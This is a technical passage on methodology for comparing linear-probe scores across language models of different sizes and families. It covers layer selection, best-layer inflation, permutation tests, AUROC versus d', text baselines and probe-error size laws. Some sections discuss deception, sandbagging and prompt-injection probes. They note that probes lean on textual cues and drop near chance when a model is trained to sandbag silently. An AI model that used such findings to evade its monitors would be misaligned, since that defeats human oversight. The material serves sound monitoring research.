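Comparing the same layer number rarely makes sense for models of different depth, even when they are similar in size. *Where meaning lives* (2026) covers ten models, including GPT-OSS-20B with 24 layers and Gemma-3-27B with 62. Layer 20 is at a relative depth of 0.83 in the first and 0.32 in the second. Layer number is the right choice only if the claim is about how many layers something takes, for example that no model makes a property readable in fewer than five layers.

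Comparing layers at the same relative depth requires a rounding rule, since 0.6 of 24 layers is 14.4. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) numbers the layers from zero and rounds $0.6 \times (L-1)$ down, where $L$ is the number of layers. This gives the 14th layer of a 24-layer model and the 48th of an 80-layer model.

Averaging probe scores over layers can rank two models differently than comparing their best layers. If one model has an AUROC of 0.9 in half its layers and 0.5 in the rest, its average is 0.7. A model with 0.8 in every layer has a higher average but a lower best score.

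Probing at a fixed set of relative depths, as Wu and Wei do, gives every model the same number of attempts, whereas probing every fifth layer gives about 5 attempts in a 24-layer model and 16 in an 80-layer one.

An all-layer probe avoids the choice of layer, but if it reads all the activations side by side, it has many times more weights than a one-layer probe. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) used a much smaller design on BERT, which blends the layers before the probe reads them:

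$$h_{\text{mix}} = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell h_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$, the $s_\ell$ are positive weights that add up to 1, and $\gamma$ is an overall scale. Training fits the $s_\ell$ and $\gamma$ together with the probe. For an 80-layer model, this adds only 82 parameters to a one-layer probe. But the same probe weights apply to every layer, so a property that lies along different directions in different layers can partly cancel out.

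The weights also give a summary of location, the centre of gravity $\sum_\ell \ell\, s_\ell$. This can mislead if later layers have larger activations, because a small weight on a large vector still contributes a lot. The same work has a second summary, the expected layer, which avoids this problem. It comes from training a series of probes, the first on layer 0 only, the next on layers 0 and 1, and so on, and recording how much each added layer improves the score. If the scores in a four-layer model are 0.60, 0.70, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90, the improvements are 0.10, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.02. The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these improvements:

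$$\frac{1(0.10) + 2(0.15) + 3(0.03) + 4(0.02)}{0.30} = 1.9$$

The score is highest with all four layers, but most of the improvement comes from the first two.

### Why the best of many layers scores too high

Suppose that a model's activations carry nothing about a property, and a researcher tests a probe at each layer on 200 positive and 200 negative examples. Every probe has a true AUROC of 0.5, but the measured scores vary around it with a standard error of

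$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_0}} = \sqrt{\frac{401}{480{,}000}} \approx 0.029$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. Some studies also fold AUROC around 0.5, so that 0.45 counts as 0.55. They do this when the sign of a direction is arbitrary. Folding turns unusually low scores into high ones as well, which makes the best layer look better still.

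For $L$ independent scores from a normal distribution, the expected maximum lies above the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln L}$. With folding, $2L$ takes the place of $L$. The exact averages are somewhat lower than this limit:

| Independent layers | Average best AUROC, folded, with no signal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.55 |
| 24 | 0.56 |
| 80 | 0.58 |

The excess in the best layer's score grows slowly, as the square root of the logarithm of the number of layers. Going from 10 layers to 80 raises it by only about 40%. It is therefore a bigger problem for claims that a model encodes a property at all than for comparisons between models. A best score of 0.58 from an 80-layer model may be due to chance, but the excess differs by only about 0.013 between 24 and 80 layers. That difference could still create a false trend with model size if the real differences between models are small.

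Each layer of a real model adds an update to the activations it receives, so neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes on the same test examples. If the errors of every pair of layers have correlation $r$, the excess without folding is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$. At $r = 0.9$, the average best of 80 layers falls from 0.57 to about 0.52. Correlations in real models are probably high for neighbouring layers and lower for distant ones, so the average best should lie between 0.52 and 0.57. The excess may be no larger in the deeper model if its updates are smaller and its layers therefore more alike.

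Inflation from picking the best-scoring layer matters most for weak signals. At a true AUROC of 0.95, the standard error with the same test set is only about 0.011, and usually only a few layers score close to the best. But even this small inflation matters in a study that analyses the logarithm of probe error. If five layers each have a true AUROC of 0.95 and independent errors, the highest measured score averages about 0.963, which lowers the apparent probe error from 0.050 to 0.037. Searching over pairs of layers, one from each model, creates many more opportunities for chance results, since models with 24 and 80 layers have 1,920 pairs.

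### Choosing a layer without inflating its score

The simplest correction is to choose the layer on one set of examples and score it on another. With 2,000 labelled examples, the procedure could be:

1. Split them into 1,200 for training, 400 for validation and 400 for testing, keeping related examples (such as statements about one country) in the same part.
2. Train a probe at each layer on the training part, and tune its penalty there.
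3. Score all the probes on the validation part and choose the layer with the highest score.
4. Score only that layer's probe on the test part, and report this score.

The validation score of the chosen layer is still inflated, so the researcher should not report it as the result. The test score is an unbiased estimate for that layer, though another layer may be better. In a deep model with a flat, noisy curve, the procedure is more likely to choose a slightly worse layer, but this lowers the test score only a little because the layers are nearly equal. If labels are scarce, the researcher can repeat the split several times, choosing the layer again each time.

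The other correction keeps the best score and works out how high it would be by chance. This is a permutation test:

1. Find the best score over all layers with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels. For minimal pairs, swap the two labels in a random half of the pairs instead, so that each pair still has one of each.
3. Use these same shuffled labels at every layer, repeat the training and scoring, and keep the best score.
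4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, such as 999.
5. Count the shuffles whose best score is at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1.

If 12 of the 999 shuffles match or beat the real score, then $p = 13/1000 = 0.013$. The average of the 999 best scores is the null baseline for the whole procedure, including the search over layers.

The researcher has to use the same shuffle at every layer, because separate shuffles would remove the correlation between neighbouring layers and make the shuffled maxima too high. In the example with $r = 0.9$, their average would be 0.57 instead of 0.52, and the test would miss real but weak signals. If the researcher also tried five token positions or two kinds of probe, they have to repeat that search for each shuffle too.

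For an 80-layer model, 999 shuffles require 79,920 probe fits, though the language model has to run only once. Keeping the trained probes and shuffling only the test labels takes less compute. This is valid as long as the test labels played no part in training and the test examples are unrelated to each other.

The permutation test suits existence claims, but it doesn't correct a comparison between two models. Subtracting each model's null baseline from its best score would take too much from the better model, because inflation is smaller when the signal is strong. Choosing the layer on validation data is better for trend claims.

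### Rankings that depend on the layer

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, give an example of a ranking that changes with the choice of layers. They probed embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for search and similar tasks, to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays. The 6,049 essays covered seven languages, with proficiency levels on the European scale from A1 to C2. They trained five types of probe at every fifth layer and scored them by quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement and penalizes large errors more than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

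Three of the models belong to the Qwen3-Embedding family. The scores below are averages over the five types of probe:

| Model | Best layer, familiar collections | Average over layers, familiar collections | Best layer, new collection | Average over layers, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.684 | 0.626 | 0.427 | 0.384 |
| 4B | 0.705 | 0.661 | 0.452 | 0.372 |
| 8B | 0.712 | 0.643 | 0.453 | 0.352 |

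For the two right-hand columns, the researchers trained the probes on eight collections of essays and tested them on the ninth. On familiar collections, the 8B model ranks first by best layer, but the 4B model ranks first by average over layers. On a new collection, the 4B and 8B models are practically tied by best layer, and every smaller model ranks above every larger one by average over layers.

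Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan trace the reversal on familiar collections to one type of probe, linear regression. It averaged 0.531 over the layers of the 8B model, against 0.630 for the 4B model. Without linear regression, the 8B model leads by 0.002. The regression probably did poorly on the 8B model because it overfit. The training set had about 4,840 essays and the model has a width of 4,096, so the regression had almost as many weights as examples. Linear regression also had the lowest average of the five probe types in the two other models of that width, but the highest in the narrowest model, whose width is 768.

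Removing linear regression doesn't settle which model is better. Averaged over layers, the 4B model still does better by about 0.02 with two of the remaining probe types, and the 8B model does better by a similar amount with the other two. The difference was also statistically significant at only one of the layers tested. The two models therefore seem about equally good, and neither the difference between 0.712 and 0.705 nor that between 0.643 and 0.661 shows an effect of size.

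Layer choice can also change the size slope without changing the order. Odonnat and colleagues probed nine models from three families on 24 text classification tasks. These are their average accuracies for the smallest and largest model of each family, using the ordinary activations after a layer:

| Family | Final layer (%) | Gain | 60% depth (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | 55.5 to 57.6 | 2.1 | 56.1 to 58.3 | 2.2 |
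| Llama3, 1B to 8B | 56.6 to 59.9 | 3.3 | 55.5 to 61.3 | 5.8 |
| Gemma3, 1B to 12B | 59.1 to 61.5 | 2.4 | 59.3 to 62.6 | 3.3 |

In Llama3, the gain from size is almost twice as large at 60% depth as at the final layer, while in Qwen3 it is nearly the same at both depths. Size therefore appears to affect the two families similarly when final layers are compared, but differently at 60% depth. The choice of layer also reverses the order of the two smallest models from Qwen3 and Llama3.

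Odonnat and colleagues call the best score over all locations an "oracle" result because finding it requires the test scores. They also tested one fixed location, a rescaled copy of the activations inside the layer at 60% depth. Its score was within 0.7 percentage points of the oracle for every model. This is encouraging for fixed depths, but 60% is the average of the best depths in these same nine models, so it needs testing on others. Their probes used activations averaged over all the tokens in a text, and the best depth may be different for a probe that uses only the last token.

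A similar problem may explain a conflict in research that compares language models with human readers. Earlier studies found that smaller models predict reading behaviour better, while larger ones predict brain recordings better. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) attributes the conflict to inconsistent treatment of the internal layers, such as using only the final one. It measured how improbable each word was under each layer's predictions, and found that a layer before the last usually matched the human data best. With all layers included, large models matched both kinds of data well. Some of this improvement could come from having more layers to choose from, so the comparison is worth repeating with layers chosen on separate data.

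### Does relative depth line up the same computations?

Relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers, puts every model on an axis from 0 to 1, but models may not do similar things at similar points on it. A deeper model might spread the same computation over more layers, in which case relative depth is the right axis. It might instead do that computation in its first layers and use the extra ones for something new, in which case layer number is better. Or it might organise its computation differently, so that neither axis works.

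Tracking several properties at once can help show whether a deeper model stretches the same computation over more layers or adds layers after the same early work. Suppose that in a 24-layer model three properties first reach 90% of their peak, measured above the null baseline, at layers 6, 12 and 18. If an 80-layer model stretches the same computation, they should reach that point at about layers 20, 40 and 60. If the extra layers come after the same early work, they should still reach it at about layers 6, 12 and 18. A result such as 20, 24 and 60 would fit neither. A single property can't test this well, because any two curves that rise once can be lined up by stretching the layer axis.

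*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) provides the best evidence for stretching. Csordás, Manning and Potts fitted linear maps from the activations of a shallower model to those of a deeper one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. They also found that in Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2, layers in the second half contribute much less to the activations than layers in the first half. So equal steps in relative depth don't correspond to equal amounts of computation, even if the models compute things in the same order.

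The best layers align less closely across model families. Odonnat and colleagues found that the best depth was around 70% in Qwen3 and near 50% in Llama3 and Gemma3. Comparing all three at 50% would therefore test Llama3 and Gemma3 near their best layers, but Qwen3 well before its best layer. Training can cause a similar shift even between models of equal depth. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) probed a Dutch BERT model and a multilingual one, both with 12 layers, and found that the most informative layers were consistently earlier in the multilingual model.

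Matching layers by relative depth can fail within a family too. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* reports that the best layer for evaluation awareness moves from late to early as Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models grow. The curve across layers may also change shape. The LessWrong post *I have been poking around with LLMs, and I found some results* describes two peaks in how strongly Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B represent relations and analogies, at layers 12–16 and 25–33. Both models have 80 layers, so the peaks lie at relative depths of about 0.15–0.20 and 0.31–0.41. Uniform rescaling cannot align two peaks with a single peak in a smaller model. The author had not released the code when the post appeared, so the finding needs independent confirmation. If it is right, a study that starts at a relative depth of 0.4, as Wu and Wei's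 does in most families, would miss the first peak and most of the second.

How much the choice of layers matters depends on the property. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* found that parts of speech were most readable in BERT's lower layers, followed higher up by sentence structure, names, the roles of participants in an event, and which expressions refer to the same thing. Li and Subramani tested how far such patterns hold in newer models in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2026), titled *Echoes of BERT* in one preprint version. The published version covers six languages and 25 models, from BERT Base to Qwen2.5-7B. It concentrates on two properties of words, inflection (such as whether a verb is in the past tense) and lexical identity (which dictionary word a form belongs to, such as "walk" for "walked").

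Li and Subramani found that linear probes could read inflection throughout the models, while lexical identity was prominent in early layers and weakened with depth. Most choices of layer should therefore support the same conclusion about whether a model encodes inflection. For lexical identity, comparing early layers measures how well each model encodes the word, but a lower score at a relative depth of 0.8 may only mean that one model has discarded more of that information by then.

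## Which score and which baselines allow a fair comparison?

Suppose a probe's AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.55 between the smallest and largest model of one family, and from 0.90 to 0.95 in another family. Both gains are 0.05, but probe error ($1 - \text{AUROC}$) falls by 10% in the first family, from 0.50 to 0.45, and by 50% in the second, from 0.10 to 0.05.

Another scale is d-prime, which comes from the study of perception:

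$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If the probe's scores for positive and negative examples follow two bell curves of equal width, $d'$ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. It is 0 at chance and has no upper limit.

| Change in AUROC | Gain in AUROC | Cut in probe error | Gain in $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
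| 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.05 | 10% | 0.18 |
| 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.15 | 30% | 0.54 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.05 | 50% | 0.51 |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.01 | 50% | 0.39 |

The rise from 0.50 to 0.65 is the largest of the four in AUROC and, narrowly, in $d'$, but it cuts probe error by a smaller fraction than the rise from 0.98 to 0.99 does. The choice of scale never changes which of two models does better on a single task, because a higher AUROC always means a lower error and a higher $d'$. The choice matters when a researcher compares gains, fits a slope against model size or averages over tasks.

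Probe error suits monitoring, because halving it halves the number of wrongly ordered pairs. $d'$ is a more natural measure of how far apart a model places two classes, but it assumes that the scores in each class follow a bell curve. If one family has the steeper trend in probe error and another has the steeper trend in $d'$, a paper that claims one of them benefits more from size has to say which measure it means.

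### Ceilings and averages

If each step up in model size halves the probe error, AUROC might rise from 0.80 to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.975. The gains shrink from 0.10 to 0.025, so the trend seems to level off even though the error halves each time. Wu and Wei found this pattern in the seven Qwen2.5 models. As size increases, AUROC bends towards 1, while the logarithm of probe error falls in a straight line.

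Changing the scale does not help when the test is too easy. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, probed four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, using system prompts that told the models to answer honestly or to lie. The AUROCs were 0.999 at 1B, 0.998 at 4B, 0.999 at 12B and 1.000 at 27B. On the error scale, the 4B model appears to have twice the error of the 1B model, and the 27B model has an error of zero, which has no logarithm. But the 95% interval for the 4B model's AUROC runs from 0.996 to 1.0, so its error could be anywhere from 0 to 0.004. Harder test examples are needed to tell whether size matters.

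Averaging over tasks causes a related problem, because a gain of 0.03 in AUROC removes a larger share of the remaining mistakes on an easy task than on a hard one. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, tested probes on BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of English minimal pairs that each test one grammatical contrast. Across six models, the probes scored between 0.81 and 0.99 on agreement (such as "the dogs bark" against "the dogs barks") but only between 0.63 and 0.84 on quantifiers. A small gain on agreement can remove half of the remaining mistakes, yet it raises the average no more than an equal gain on quantifiers.

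Averaging $d'$ instead of AUROC can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A has an AUROC of 0.99 on one task and 0.60 on another, and model B has 0.94 and 0.66. Model B has the higher mean AUROC, 0.800 against 0.795, but model A has the higher mean $d'$, 1.82 against 1.39. It is safer to compare the models task by task and report the differences before averaging.

### Counting successes

Another option is to count the tasks on which a probe succeeds. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, did this for 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a difference-of-means direction from 1,600 sentences, using the final layer's activations at the closing punctuation mark. The training sentences came from linguistics papers and a textbook, while the test sentences came from BLiMP, so the probe was tested on material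 unlike its training set. They repeated this 100 times with different random samples and used probes trained on shuffled labels as a null baseline.

Li and Kim counted a probe as successful on a BLiMP dataset if its mean accuracy was at least 5 percentage points above the null baseline and the difference was significant in a Welch t-test with Holm-Bonferroni correction. They chose the 5-point margin by probing the word just before a sentence becomes ungrammatical, where there is no error to detect yet. Accuracy there ranged from 2.62 points below the baseline to 1.65 points above it.

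The success rate ranged from 13.4% in Pythia-14m (9 of 67 datasets) to 94.0% in Qwen3-14B (63 of 67). Average accuracy varied in a similar way, because failed probes score near 50% and lower a model's average. The success rate is easier to interpret, but it doesn't show how accurate the successful probes are. In the five models with the strongest signals, successful probes averaged only 66.6% accuracy on English.

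Model size was the best predictor of the success rate. In a second experiment, Li and Kim trained probes on one BLiMP dataset and tested them on another, using every combination of 40 datasets. Size explained 59.0% of the variance in success rates at the end of the sentence and 51.5% at the word where the error appears. The top model at the end of the sentence was now Llama-3.1-8B, with 94.38%, so the ranking of the best models depends on the sentences used to train the probe.

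These figures pool nine Pythia models, five OLMo, four GPT-2, four Qwen3 and three Llama models without adjusting for family. Every model below 600 million parameters is a Pythia or GPT-2 model, and both families are older and were trained on much less text than Qwen3. Some of the variance that Li and Kim attribute to size may therefore come from training data. The nine Pythia models alone, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, would give a cleaner test of the effect of size.

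### Do success counts measure statistical power?

A count of significant results can depend more on the size of the test set than on the strength of the signal. If the true AUROC is 0.55, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects the signal about 22% of the time with 50 positive and 50 negative test examples, and about 99% of the time with 1,000 of each. Li and Kim's comparison between models avoids this problem because it uses the same BLiMP datasets, of 2,000 sentences each, for every model.

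More repeated runs could also inflate a count by making smaller differences significant, but the 5-point margin prevents this here. Even if accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, a 5-point difference over 100 runs on each side would be 3.5 standard errors. That passes the strictest Holm-Bonferroni threshold for 67 tests, so the margin probably determines whether a difference counts in almost every case.

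The size of the training set, 1,600 sentences, still affects statistical power. In a simple case, every activation value varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and grammaticality shifts the activations by 0.8 along one direction. A difference-of-means probe would be right about 57.9% of the time at a width of 768, as in the smallest GPT-2, and 53.9% at a width of 4,096, as in OLMo-7B. The GPT-2 probe would count as a success and the OLMo probe as a failure, although the signal is equally strong in both. In Li and Kim's results, the larger models, which are mostly wider, have more successes, so this effect can't explain their trend, but it may make the trend look weaker than it is.

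Requiring a margin can also exaggerate small differences between models. A model that beats the null baseline by 4 points on every dataset gets a success rate of 0%, while one that beats it by 6 points gets 100%. Reporting the success rate at several margins, such as 3, 5 and 10 points, would show how much the comparison depends on the margin.

The datasets are not independent either. Eight of the 40 in the second experiment test agreement between a determiner and its noun ("this dog", "these dogs"), so a model that handles this one rule can succeed on all eight.

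### What the text alone gives away

Shuffled labels show how much of a probe's score is due to chance, control tasks show how much is due to the probe itself, and untrained copies of the model show how much is due to its architecture. Text baselines show how much of the score can be reached from the words alone, without the model under study.

The simplest text baseline is a bag-of-words classifier, such as a logistic regression on the words in a text, ignoring their order. Many versions use TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. Wu and Wei ran a bag-of-words classifier on 14 public safety datasets and got AUROCs from 0.70 to 1.00. On the same datasets, an all-layer probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached a median AUROC of 0.90 with only 32 labels, which leaves little room for a larger model to do better.

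The embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined any words, gives a similar baseline from inside the model. A researcher has to average its vectors over all the tokens of the text, because if the probe reads only the last token of a fixed prompt template, that token's embedding is the same for every example and the baseline is 0.5 even when the words in the text predict the label.

A stronger baseline is a separate model that is given only the text and takes word order and meaning into account. It should be the same for every model in the comparison. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used prompted and fine-tuned language models as baselines of this kind, along with a TF-IDF classifier as a lower bound. Combining a probe with one of these baselines often worked better than either alone, which suggests that the probes detected information the baselines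 missed.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, show how much the choice of test examples matters. Their probes predict three things about a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs a calculation or similar processing, and whether it changes anything in an external system. One test used ordinary requests. The other used requests worded to suggest a wrong label, such as a question about a report titled "Current Stock" that already states the number asked for. The scores are the percentage of requests with all three labels right:

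| Classifier | 920 ordinary requests | 220 misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.26 | 38.64 |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02 | 60.45 |
| Probe on Qwen 3 8B | 92.50 | 62.27 |

The probes' lead over the bag of words at least doubled on the misleading requests, so results on the ordinary requests understated how much the activations add. The order of the two models also reversed, but they differ by only four requests on the misleading set, which is too few to rank them.

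When every model reads the same texts, the text baseline is the same for all of them, so subtracting it from each AUROC changes neither the order of the models nor the gaps between them. When each model writes its own answers, the baseline can differ between models, and subtracting it can create a trend across models that is absent from the raw AUROCs.

In Kumar's study, for example, the AUROC gap between the probe and a TF-IDF classifier rose from 0.442 at 1B to 0.522 at 27B. The probe scored almost exactly 1 at both sizes, so nearly all of the increase comes from the text classifier, whose AUROC fell from about 0.557 to 0.478. With 400 test examples, 0.478 is within one standard error of chance. Kumar takes the wider gap as a sign that larger models encode deception in ways more distinct from surface features of the text, but also notes that a baseline below 0.5 inflates the gap.

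The baseline was probably also unfair because the text classifier presumably saw only the answers, while the probe read activations computed after the model had processed the system prompt. The label in this dataset comes from that prompt, so a classifier that read it should have scored close to 1. Of the answers labelled deceptive, 29–41% were correct, and at 4B the probe detected these as well as it detected real lies (AUROC 0.999 against 0.998). The probe seems to detect the instruction to lie, whether or not the model follows it.

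### Removing the textual evidence

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested how much probes depend on text that reveals the behaviour they are meant to detect. It covered sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy and bias. System prompts and written-out reasoning often mention such behaviour, so the researchers filtered out those tokens and scored the probes again. AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

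They also trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. On these models, probes reached an AUROC of 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation. The sandbagging probe was barely better than chance once the text no longer revealed the answer. Part of the drop may be because a model trained to sandbag represents sandbagging differently from one that follows a prompt. Even so, if probes on two models both score 0.89 when the text reveals the behaviour, their scores could differ widely when it doesn't.

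*The Illusion of Intent*, also from ICML 2026, reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. Their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. A score that far below chance means the probes ranked the benign request above the malicious one in almost every pair, so the remaining text still carried information about the label. This is good evidence that the probes relied on particular words. Researchers would have to train new probes on the altered text to find out whether the activations also encode intent.

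Cues can also come from layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (ICLR 2026) varied prompt format separately from prompt purpose and found that the probes mostly responded to benchmark-style formatting.

Such cues can hide a real difference between models. Suppose an obvious word is enough to rank the positive example above the negative one in 80% of pairs, and only the other 20% require the model to represent the property. If a small model gets 60% of those harder pairs right and a large one 80%, their AUROCs are $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.92$ and $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$, so a difference of 0.20 on the harder pairs becomes a difference of only 0.04 in AUROC.

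Surface features can also create a false difference between models. When Kumar tested deception probes on answers in eight unusual styles, such as pirate or Shakespearean speech, probes on the larger models looked more fragile, and those at 27B fell to chance. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the average AUROC on the other four was 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. The apparent effect of size had come from training data with too little variety in style.

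### How minimal pairs help

Minimal pairs rule out topic, length and shared wording as cues, but the words that differ can still reveal the label. If false statements about military service always named the Marine Corps and true ones always named the Army, a probe could score perfectly by recognising "Marine Corps".

Wu and Wei reduce this risk by taking each false answer from another true statement. The Marine Corps, a wrong answer for Bruce Darnell, is correct for someone else, so the name alone is little help in telling whether a statement is true. They also drop facts in which the subject and the answer share a word. For their pairs of harmful and harmless requests, they track words that keep appearing on only one side and use them on the other side in later pairs.

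Minimal pairs still leave some cues in the text. For statements that one thing is a subclass of another, a classifier given one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.61 from spelling alone. A text baseline is therefore worth running on minimal pairs too, separately for each kind of statement.

Li and Kim's sentence pairs can reveal whether a probe is using something other than grammaticality. In "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump", the error appears at the verb, so a probe at the word before it should not be able to distinguish the two sentences. None of the 25 models showed a signal at that word.

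Minimal pairs can't remove a cue that comes with the property being tested. An ungrammatical sentence is usually less probable than its grammatical partner, so a probe might detect improbable text instead of bad grammar. Li and Kim tested this by reversing the relationship in the training data, drawing grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. No model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.19 points, and most models kept nearly all of their successful probes. The smallest models kept fewer, so some of their original successes may have depended on probability.

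## How does probe error change with model size in different families?

In a study published in October 2026, Wu and Wei varied model size, model family, task, probe type and the number of labels together, so their results show how much the effect of size depends on the other four factors.

The 20 models in their main results are all base models, trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Seven are Qwen2.5 models (0.5B to 72B) and four are from the newer Qwen3.5 family (0.8B to 9B). The rest are four Gemma-4 models from Google (E2B to 31B), three Ministral-3 models from Mistral (3B to 14B) and two OLMo-3 models from the Allen Institute for AI (7B and 32B).

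Each of the six tasks has a yes-or-no label. Truth and sycophancy use the same facts. In the policy violation task, the label is whether a piece of content breaks a given policy clause. In the other three, the label is whether a request is harmful. The request appears alone in the general harm task, inside a jailbreak prompt in the jailbreak task, and inside data that an AI agent reads in the prompt injection task. These three tasks also share their requests, so the six tasks draw on only three sets of examples. A trend that appears in all six is therefore weaker evidence than the same trend across six unrelated datasets.

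One of the two probe types uses only the last token at a single layer. The other, the all-layer probe, scores every token, smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens and takes the highest smoothed score as the score of the whole text. Wu and Wei trained both types with ten different numbers of labels, from 32 to 1 million, and repeated each run with three random seeds. The full design has 7,200 probes.

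### The size law

For each family and task, Wu and Wei took the probe errors at the largest number of labels and fitted

$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

where $E$ is the probe error and $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. $A$ is the fitted error of a model with 1 billion parameters, and $\alpha$ is the size slope. Each doubling of model size multiplies the error by $2^{-\alpha}$.

With the all-layer probe on truth, the error falls from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest. The fit gives $\alpha = 0.216$, so each doubling lowers the error by about 14%. No model's error is more than 0.012 from the fitted value, and $R^2$ is 0.94 on the logarithm of the error. These are the fits for all five families:

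| Family | Number of sizes | $A$ | $\alpha$ | Error multiplied per doubling | Fitted error at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 0.133 | 0.405 | 0.76 | 0.057 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 0.145 | 0.335 | 0.79 | 0.072 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 0.107 | 0.104 | 0.93 | 0.086 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.147 | 0.216 | 0.86 | 0.094 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 0.152 | 0.174 | 0.89 | 0.106 |

The last column is calculated from the fitted constants. The families can be compared fairly at 8B because that size lies within the range each one covers.

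At 8B, the fitted error of OLMo-3 is almost twice that of Qwen3.5. The gap between Qwen3.5 and Qwen2.5 can also be expressed as a difference in size, by dividing the difference in log error by the drop per doubling of Qwen2.5:

$$\frac{\ln(0.0938 / 0.0573)}{0.216 \times \ln 2} \approx 3.3$$

A Qwen2.5 model would need roughly 79B parameters, about 3.3 doublings from 8B, to match the probe error of an 8B Qwen3.5 model. This is consistent with the measured error of the 72B Qwen2.5 model, 0.056, which is close to the 0.057 that the fit gives for Qwen3.5 at 8B. In a comparison that pools the families, a difference this large could easily hide the effect of size or be mistaken for it.

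The gap between two families also depends on model size, because their slopes differ. Qwen3.5 leads Ministral-3 by 0.010 at 3B and by 0.029 at 8B.

### Slopes on the other tasks

With both probe types, the error falls with size in every combination of the six tasks and five families. The slopes vary widely, though. For the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5 they are:

| Task | $A$ | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
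| General harm | 0.054 | 0.412 |
| Sycophancy | 0.115 | 0.411 |
| Truth | 0.147 | 0.216 |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.207 |
| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.189 |
| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.162 |

A family can have a steep slope on one task and a nearly flat one on another. Gemma-4's slope is 0.335 on truth but 0.04 on policy violation. Policy violation has some of the flattest slopes in other families too, possibly because its labels are noisier. They come from a mix of human votes, category lists and judgements by language models, and wrong labels in the test set limit how far the error can fall.

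The slope on truth may partly reflect how many facts a model knows. Larger models tend to know more obscure facts, and a probe can hardly tell whether Bruce Darnell served in the Army if the model never learned it. The sycophancy task partly controls for this, because Wu and Wei kept only the facts for which Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct accepted the true statement and rejected the false one. The slope is still steeper on sycophancy than on truth, which suggests that size does more than add facts. But only about one pair in eight passed this filter, whereas a model guessing at random would pass one in four, so the small model probably got some of the remaining facts right by luck.

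The slopes also depend on the choice of probe. On truth in Qwen2.5, the slope $\alpha$ is 0.216 for the all-layer probe and 0.279 for the last-token probe. With a million labels, the all-layer probe leads by 0.08 AUROC at 0.5B but by less than 0.005 at 32B and 72B. Reading every layer and token helps the smallest model most, which flattens the trend with size. The all-layer probe has the smaller slope in 22 of the 30 combinations of task and family.

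### How the label budget changes the effect of size

With very few labels, every model is near chance, and with many labels each one levels off at the error that the size law describes. Wu and Wei connect the two with a label law:

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $D$ is the number of labels, and $0.5 - E(N)$ is the distance from chance to the model's error floor. The fraction is the share of that distance that remains. It is 1 with no labels and falls to one half when $D = B/\sqrt{N}$, so $B$ is the number of labels that takes a 1B model halfway to its floor. A model four times larger needs half as many labels to get halfway.

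For the all-layer probe on truth in Qwen2.5, $B$ is 3,427. The 72B model has a floor of 0.058. With 1,000 labels, $D\sqrt{N}$ is about 8,530, so the remaining share is $3{,}427 / 11{,}957 = 0.287$, and the error is $0.058 + 0.442 \times 0.287 = 0.185$. The same calculation for other label counts gives:

| Labels | Error at 0.5B | Error at 72B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.493 | 0.412 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
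| 1,000 | 0.444 | 0.185 | 0.26 | 2.4 |
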